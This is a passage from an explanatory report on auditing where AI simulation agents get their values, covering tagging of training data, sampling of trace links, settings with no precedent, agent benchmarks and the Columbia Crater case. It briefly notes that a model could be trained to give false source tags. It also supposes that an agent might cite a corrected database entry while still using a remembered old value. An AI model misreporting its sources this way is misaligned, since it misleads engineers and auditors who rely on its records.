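Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples influenced a model's output. Influence functions, a common approach, estimate how the probability of an output would change if a given training example had been weighted slightly more. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation for large models and can become unstable when training goes through several stages with different data, as it usually does. It also requires the model's weights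 and training data, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that the major developers keep their data secret.

Full access might not help much with a common value. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models, contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If thousands of its pages mention an intensity of 5%, deleting any one would barely affect the output, so an auditor couldn't usefully treat a single page as the source.

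DebugLM, built by Mo and colleagues, puts the record into the model during training. Each training dataset gets a tag. The model is trained on every example twice, once in its normal form and once with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model gives a tag after its answer.

Mo and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including medical conversations and facts about fictional authors. On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. A separate small model that only classified finished answers did slightly better, at about 98%. The 96% figure is weak evidence that the tags show where an answer came from, because the datasets are so different that a reader could often guess the right one from the topic. A harder test, in which the answer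 had to be a single letter, gives better evidence. Methods that compare the answer's wording with the training texts became much less accurate, while DebugLM's tags remained mostly correct.

The tag is still the model's prediction, not a record of what happened inside it. It names only a dataset, so for the 5% value it might give "engineering forums" but not the specific post. Developers have to build tagging in from the start, and nobody knows whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. Somebody could also train a model to give false tags. For the models engineers use today, the accurate entry is still "written by the model, no source found".

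### How many links to check

A program can match all 200 links in a file set, but alteration tests and reading handbook pages take time, so an auditor will usually do those for a sample. If 5% of the links in a large set are false, each randomly chosen link has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 59 of them are all sound is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8%. An auditor who checks 59 links and finds no fault can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the links are false.

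This assumes that the check recognizes every false link. If it catches only 60% of them, each pick has a 3% chance of exposing one, and the chance of finding none rises to 0.97⁵⁹, or about 17%. The auditor would need 99 picks to get back below 5%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks links from the whole set. Checking everything in two files is quicker, but it finds no errors if they are all in a third.

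Even if all 59 sampled links are correct, the check gives little protection against a single serious error. If one link out of 200 is false, the sample has a 70.5% chance (141/200) of missing it. Suppose the false link is the one for the surrounding air pressure, which sets the nozzle's total pressure and so the mass flow. The auditor could correctly report that very few links are false but miss the one that makes the result wrong.

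The remedy is to check every influential value and sample the rest. If 10 of the 200 values are influential, the same total of 59 checks covers all 10 and 49 of the other 190.

| What is wrong | Chance of missing it with 59 random links | Chance of missing it with 10 influential and 49 other links |
|---|---|---|
| One false link, on an influential value | 70.5% | 0% |
| One false link, on another value | 70.5% | 74.2% |
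| Ten false links, all on other values | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Checking every influential value therefore takes little away from the checking of other values. It does overrepresent influential values in the sample, so the auditor has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. If 1 of the 10 influential links and 2 of the 49 other links checked are false, the estimate for the whole set is 1 + 190 × 2/49, or about 9 false links in 200 (4.4%). Dividing 3 by 59 would give 5.1%.

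### Whether the true origin matters

An engineer could object that much of this effort is pointless. If the handbook gives 1.4 for dry air and the nozzle contains dry air, the value is right whether the model took it from the page or from its training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a similar case in medicine, where a model recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A doctor who reads the document still has good evidence for the interaction.

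The objection is correct when auditors are checking whether a value is justified. A design reviewer deciding whether an input was selected correctly can judge the page on its merits. The record should then list the page as support for the value, not as its origin.

A matching citation is less convincing where documents disagree. A model that has already written 5% for the turbulence intensity can find a textbook that recommends 5% and pass over one that recommends 1%. The citation is correct, but it is weak evidence for 5% because the search was almost certain to find support for that value. A reviewer would need to see the range of published values.

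The objection fails when the audit examines the process that produced the file. A company needs to know where a value actually came from if it is investigating how a wrong value got into a simulation, or if it wants to reuse the agent. Suppose the company corrects a wrong viscosity in its material database. An agent that reads the database will use the new value in the next simulation, but one that writes the viscosity from memory may keep using the old value and cite the corrected entry as its source.

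## Settings that match no documented example

An auditor can check a trace link only if it leads to a source, and some settings have no documented example to link to. An undocumented setting is a value or combination of values that appears in no example or reference available to the agent. One example is the nozzle case's combination of sonicFoam and k-epsilon, which no OpenFOAM tutorial seems to use. OpenFOAM has 4 tutorials that use sonicFoam and 83 that use k-epsilon, but in the worked example by Fan and colleagues, none of the 4 has solver settings for k or epsilon.

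### Four kinds of departure

A setting can depart from the documented examples in four ways. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

| Departure | Example for the nozzle | What a trace link can show |
|---|---|---|
| A value between documented values | Pressure ratio of 2.6, with examples at 2.3 and 3 | The examples on either side |
| A new combination of documented parts | sonicFoam with k-epsilon | A source for each part, but none for the pair |
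| A value outside the documented range | Pressure ratio of 10, with no example above 3 | The nearest example and the distance to it |
| A model with no precedent | A turbulence model that an engineer wrote for this nozzle | The author, the equations and the version of the code |

A value between two documented examples is usually the safest departure from them. *AutoFOAM* (2026), a paper on another OpenFOAM agent, tested 110 requests with new dimensions and operating conditions. All of them ran without a fatal error, though that doesn't show whether the results were right. The requests stayed within the solvers and geometries that the agent supports, and the paper warns that accuracy falls outside them. The agent picked the wrong solver four times, always for unsteady flows past cylinders near the dividing line between two solvers.

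The flow pattern can also change between two documented examples. In the nozzle experiments that Fan and colleagues used for comparison, the gas separates from the walls in one pattern at a pressure ratio of 3 and in another at 2.3. If an agent interpolates a setting for 2.6, these two examples don't show which pattern to expect. The trace link should therefore name both examples, so that an engineer can check how the flow changes between them.

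New combinations of settings are harder to notice because each setting has a good source. In a test by Yin and colleagues, an agent was asked to simulate flow through a square bend for 500 iterations. It started from a tutorial that contained a rule to stop once the remaining numerical errors were small, and the run ended after 145 iterations without an error message. The 500 could have been correctly traced to the request and the stopping rule to the tutorial, but the two settings conflict. The full version of the agent found the rule, deleted it and reran the case to 500 iterations.

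Numerical values can also form new combinations. If one example has hot gas at low pressure and another has cold gas at high pressure, a nozzle with hot gas at high pressure has both values within the documented ranges, but no documented example combines them.

### When the example exists but the agent lacks it

A setting may look undocumented only because the agent's library is incomplete. Kumar measured this for the OpenFOAM agent IteraSim RAG using 28 test requests, each with a list of terms that a good set-up would need, such as file names and model names. The share of these terms found in the retrieved passages made up 80% of the score, and the name of the right solver made up the other 20%.

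The average score was 77.9%, but a request for a column of particles in a gas scored only 26.7%, which is consistent with finding three of nine terms and missing the solver's name. Only a few fragments in the library mentioned the files this kind of simulation needs. A request for a hot room with rising air scored 33.3%, which rose to about 67% when Kumar accepted synonyms, such as "gravity vector" for the numbers (0 -9.81 0). Accepting synonyms did not help the particle case, and Kumar calls that case a genuine gap in the library.

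More documents would probably fix this, though Kumar has not tested it. The gap is hard to see because the search typically returns its five best passages even when none are useful. A log of what the model received would therefore look much the same for the particle column as for a well-documented case. Logging which needed terms were missing would help, but someone would first have to list those terms.

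### A search that relaxes its conditions

PhyNiKCE, the agent of Fan and colleagues, has two ways of dealing with a missing example. For physical properties and for boundary conditions that it has to infer, it relaxes its search in a fixed order. For the nozzle's 0/k file, it would look for that file in:

1. tutorials with sonicFoam and k-epsilon;
2. tutorials with sonicFoam and any turbulence model;
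3. tutorials with k-epsilon and any compressible solver;
4. tutorials with k-epsilon and any solver;
5. tutorials with any compressible solver;
6. any tutorial.

The search stops at the first query that finds something and passes a handful of examples to the model. Query 1 finds nothing here. Query 2 probably finds nothing either, since the sonicFoam tutorials have no solver settings for k. Query 3 could find one of the few compressible k-epsilon tutorials. The model would then receive a correctly written 0/k file, but the turbulence energy value in it would be for a different flow.

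Fan and colleagues keep the solver for as long as possible because it determines the main equations. They describe query 3 as a guardrail, since it prevents the agent from applying a constant-density set-up to a compressible flow. However, query 4 removes this guardrail, and the search reaches it only after finding no compressible k-epsilon tutorial. Any match query 4 returns for the nozzle must therefore be a constant-density case. Query 6 has the same problem, because it runs only after query 5 has found no compressible tutorial containing the file.

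An auditor therefore needs to know which query found the example. The source "OpenFOAM tutorial" with a file path is accurate whether the example came from query 1 or query 6, but an example from query 6 is much weaker support. Recording the query number would take one more field.

### What a frequency tells an auditor

For solver controls in system/fvSolution, PhyNiKCE merges the two groups of tutorials into one template, taking each entry from the group where it is more common. It then drops entries whose frequency is at or below a threshold (0.3 in the worked example).

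| Entry | 83 k-epsilon tutorials | 4 sonicFoam tutorials | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (pressure) | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| U (velocity) | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| rho (density) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| k | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| epsilon | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The result has everything the nozzle needs, although no single tutorial does. This is a sensible way to get a first draft, but the frequencies are weaker evidence for a setting than they look.

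The 1.0 for density means 4 of 4 tutorials, while the 0.78 for epsilon means about 65 of 83. A record should give these counts, since the decimals hide the difference in sample size. If sonicFoam cases included some entry only half the time, all four tutorials would still include it one time in 16. Even the 65 may overstate the evidence, because people often write a tutorial by adapting an older one, and a setting can spread without anyone reconsidering it.

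The frequency also measures only how common an entry is, regardless of the values inside it. About 44 of the k-epsilon tutorials have a pressure entry. Suppose 15 of them share one block of settings and the other 29 use various others. The rule picks the block that the 15 share, which is used by only 18% of all the k-epsilon tutorials, but "p: 0.53" in the log could lead a reader to think that most tutorials use it.

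The 0.25 for pressure is odd because sonicFoam solves for pressure in every run, so all four tutorials must have a setting for it. The count of exact names probably missed some of these settings, because OpenFOAM lets one entry cover several fields with a name pattern such as "p.*". If so, the number reflects how field names were written in the tutorials, yet it determines where the nozzle's pressure settings come from. If the sonicFoam group had been the only evidence, 0.25 would have fallen below the threshold and the rule would have deleted a setting that the solver needs to run.

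No tutorial uses sonicFoam and k-epsilon together, so none of these frequencies describes the combination. An auditor has to look at how cases without a matching tutorial perform.

### Results outside the tutorials

Fan and colleagues tested this by leaving out all tutorial cases and using 13 set-ups based on published studies of a wing section and the nozzle. They compared a baseline that followed the design of ChatCFD, an earlier agent, with a partial system that used the new searches only for the first draft and a full system that also used them for repairs. Each version had 100 runs, and the language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. A run counted as accurate if it worked, gave physically valid results and matched the specifications in the study.

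| Set-up | Runs | Baseline | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 26 | 40 | 51 |
| Wing section, constant density | 50 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Nozzle, compressible | 50 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Nozzle, rhoCentralFoam with k-epsilon | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nozzle, sonicFoam with k-epsilon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The overall improvement is large, but all three versions scored only 2 of 10 on rhoCentralFoam with k-epsilon, the paper's own example of a combination without a tutorial. Ten runs are too few to prove that the method fails on new combinations, since a system that succeeds 40% of the time would score 2 or lower in about one in six sets of ten runs. Still, the test provides no evidence that the relaxed search helps in the case Fan and colleagues use to explain it. The running example, sonicFoam with k-epsilon at a pressure ratio of 2.3, worked in 2 of 5 runs.

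Of the full system's 49 failed cases, 32 broke down during the run and 7 used up all 30 repair rounds. The other 10 ran to completion with a set-up that did not match the request, for example with the wing at 0° to the flow instead of 10°. This wing section is symmetric, so it produces no lift at 0°. Comparing the angle with the request would have caught the mistake, but checking it against documented examples would not, because 0° is an ordinary value that many examples could support.

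#### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 is now well behind the best models, and later agents complete far more of these cases. The best system in the benchmark by Somasekharan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and solved 25% of the 16 expert-made cases. In February 2026, Xiao and colleagues gave a coding agent nine of those cases that are close to a tutorial and told it to start from a tutorial. Using MiniMax-M2.1, the agent completed all nine, compared with four under its default instructions alone.

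The tests also included four flows around obstacles, which need a new mesh. MiniMax-M2.1 produced a usable mesh for only one. For an off-center cylinder, it copied a tutorial's mesh without moving the cylinder. GPT-5.2 completed all four, and with the default instructions it could often work out the set-up without searching the tutorials much. This helps engineers but makes auditing harder, because the less a model relies on examples, the more of its values have no source except the model.

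A run can also finish and still fail numerical or physical criteria. Yin and colleagues built 100 harder tasks from ten families of flows, including a nozzle, and ran their agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive 2026 model. It completed 72 tasks, but only 6 met all the criteria. Three older agents using the same model completed between 8 and 27 tasks, and none met the criteria. Doubling the allowed errors raised the agent's total only from 6 to 9, so strict grading doesn't explain the gap. A stronger model might do better.

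Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, found a similar gap in simulations of wind around buildings. Their basic agent earned full marks for its files and records in 28 of 30 tasks. When a separate program recomputed its figures from the raw output and compared them with references, only 6 tasks earned any credit. Adding automatic checks during the work raised that number to 17.

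### Columbia and the Crater model

The damage assessment for the space shuttle Columbia, which did not involve AI, is a well-known case of a model used outside its documented range. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

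According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), Crater was a formula fitted to impact tests, and analysts mostly used it for small debris such as ice. The test projectiles had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches. The board later estimated the volume of Columbia's foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that maximum. For projectiles of the same shape, material and speed, the formula makes the depth of the damage proportional to the diameter. The foam's diameter would be about 7.4 times that of the largest test projectile, so Crater would predict damage about 7.4 times as deep. No test had shown whether that proportion holds for such a large piece.

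Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles. They were therefore extrapolating both the formula and their experience of its errors. The foam actually broke through the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material and to which Crater didn't apply.

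On a slide prepared during the flight, engineers noted that the conditions were far outside the test data. They compared their estimate of the foam's volume at the time, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches of the tests. But this note was at the bottom of the slide, and the title suggested that the test data made the prediction conservative. A trace link to Crater would have been accurate and would have looked reassuring. It would also have needed a field showing the formula's tested range, placed where decision-makers would see it.

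NASA's standard for models and simulations was an indirect result of the accident, according to Steele (2007) in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. NASA's head appointed a group, the Diaz Team, to find the parts of the board's report that applied to the whole agency (Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*). One of the resulting measures was a standard for developing, documenting and operating models. Work began in May 2005, and NASA issued an interim version on December 1, 2006, according to slides by NASA (2010). Steele says the standard concentrates on how analysts report results and how credible those results are.

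The standard allows a model to be used outside its tested range but requires an explicit warning to the people who rely on the result. The revised standard (NASA, 2024) also splits the credibility assessment into one part for the model's capability and another for its results. This separation is useful for a model like Crater, which was a reasonable tool for small debris but a poor basis for this particular result.

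### What can stand in for a precedent

An engineer without a documented example can often find other support for a setting, and the best choice depends on the setting.

Some values follow from physics. The pressure ratio at which air reaches the speed of sound in the nozzle's throat is

((γ + 1) / 2)^(γ / (γ − 1)) = 1.2^3.5 ≈ 1.89

where γ is the heat-capacity ratio of 1.4. Nobody needs a tutorial for this number, and the derivation comes with its own limits: an ideal gas, a constant γ and no losses. If the gas is hot enough for γ to change, the engineer knows that the result has to change too. A formula fitted to tests, like Crater, gives no such warning.

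Physics can also guide an analysis when it does not supply a formula. In *Impact Modeling*, Walker (2003) studied the foam impacts for the accident investigation. A simple theory could describe damage to the tiles, but not to the leading-edge panels. Walker could still reason that the load on a panel comes from the speed perpendicular to its surface, acting over the area of contact.

The program's source code provides narrower support. The rules that PhyNiKCE takes from it apply even to combinations that no tutorial contains, but they establish only that an entry, such as the heat-capacity ratio, must be present. The program would still accept a ratio of 1.4 misprinted as 1.04.

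For numerical settings, the usual substitute for a documented example is to change the setting and check how the results change. Yin and colleagues did this for one reference case in each of their ten families. Every result stayed within its accepted range when they made the solver tolerances ten times stricter, but at least one result in each family fell outside its range when they changed a physical value, such as halving the nozzle's inlet speed. A test like this would support the nozzle's tolerance of 0.01 better than tutorials could.

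Mesh refinement works in a similar way. Suppose a simulation gives a thrust of 100 N on a coarse mesh, 104 N with cells half as wide, and 105 N after halving them again. The thrust rises by 4 N and then by 1 N. If each further change is also a quarter of the one before, the remaining changes add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 1/3 N, so the thrust approaches about 105.3 N. The engineer can then record an error of roughly 0.3% for the finest mesh.

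However, refining the mesh only shows that the program solves its equations accurately, and they may be the wrong equations. In the wing tests by Fan and colleagues, the k-epsilon simulations at 15° were stable and converged, but their pressures differed from the measurements. The k-epsilon model is known to handle that kind of flow badly, and a finer mesh would not correct the error.

Experiments are the strongest substitute for a documented example when the model is new or a value is far outside the documented range. In July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at 237 m/s at a leading-edge panel from another shuttle. It made a hole about 400 mm square, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. In an earlier test, a corner of the foam block hit first instead of the flat side, and the panel only cracked. A real test can therefore mislead if it covers only one condition, and its record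 should include details such as the angle of the block.

If none of this is possible in time, the engineer can adopt the value as an assumption and mark it for an expert to verify. The agent by Yin and colleagues does something similar by labeling each decision as an explicit requirement, a derived value, a permitted default or unresolved. An unresolved decision that affects the physical problem is supposed to block the run until someone settles it. The idea is good, but the published tests hardly exercised it because every request contained enough information to proceed. It also works only for gaps that the agent recognizes.

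Once an expert has approved a setting that departs from the documented examples, it can serve as a precedent, as the first reviewed cases did in the fuel-injector project by Xiao and colleagues. The record should state the range the review covered, or the next user may apply the setting outside that range and repeat the mistake made with Crater.

### Whether demanding precedent blocks new designs

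An engineer could fairly object that requiring documented examples would limit simulation to the kinds of things people have already built. Simulation is most useful where there is no experience to draw on. *MechFoundry* (2026) presents Claude Opus 5.5 agents' engineering analyses of 50 real objects, including toys, animals and landmarks, and few of these can have a tutorial. The requirement could even make simulations worse. An engineer who has to cite an example may choose k-epsilon because 83 tutorials use it, when a less common turbulence model would suit the nozzle better.

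An auditor does not need to insist on a documented precedent for a setting, and none of the major engineering rules requires one. A reviewer needs a reason to accept the setting, and a derivation, a refinement study or an experiment can be a better reason than an example. The record only has to state accurately which kind of reason was used. For a new design, "No example found; results unchanged with a tolerance ten times stricter" is a good entry.

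The complaint is still partly valid, because the substitutes take more work than a citation. A refinement study multiplies the computing time, and a small company may have no way to test a new turbulence model against measurements. In an early design study, the company can reasonably mark the setting as an assumption and continue. If the company later uses the same simulation to support a safety decision, someone has to do the missing work or narrow the claim, for instance by limiting the nozzle to pressure ratios that the company has tested.
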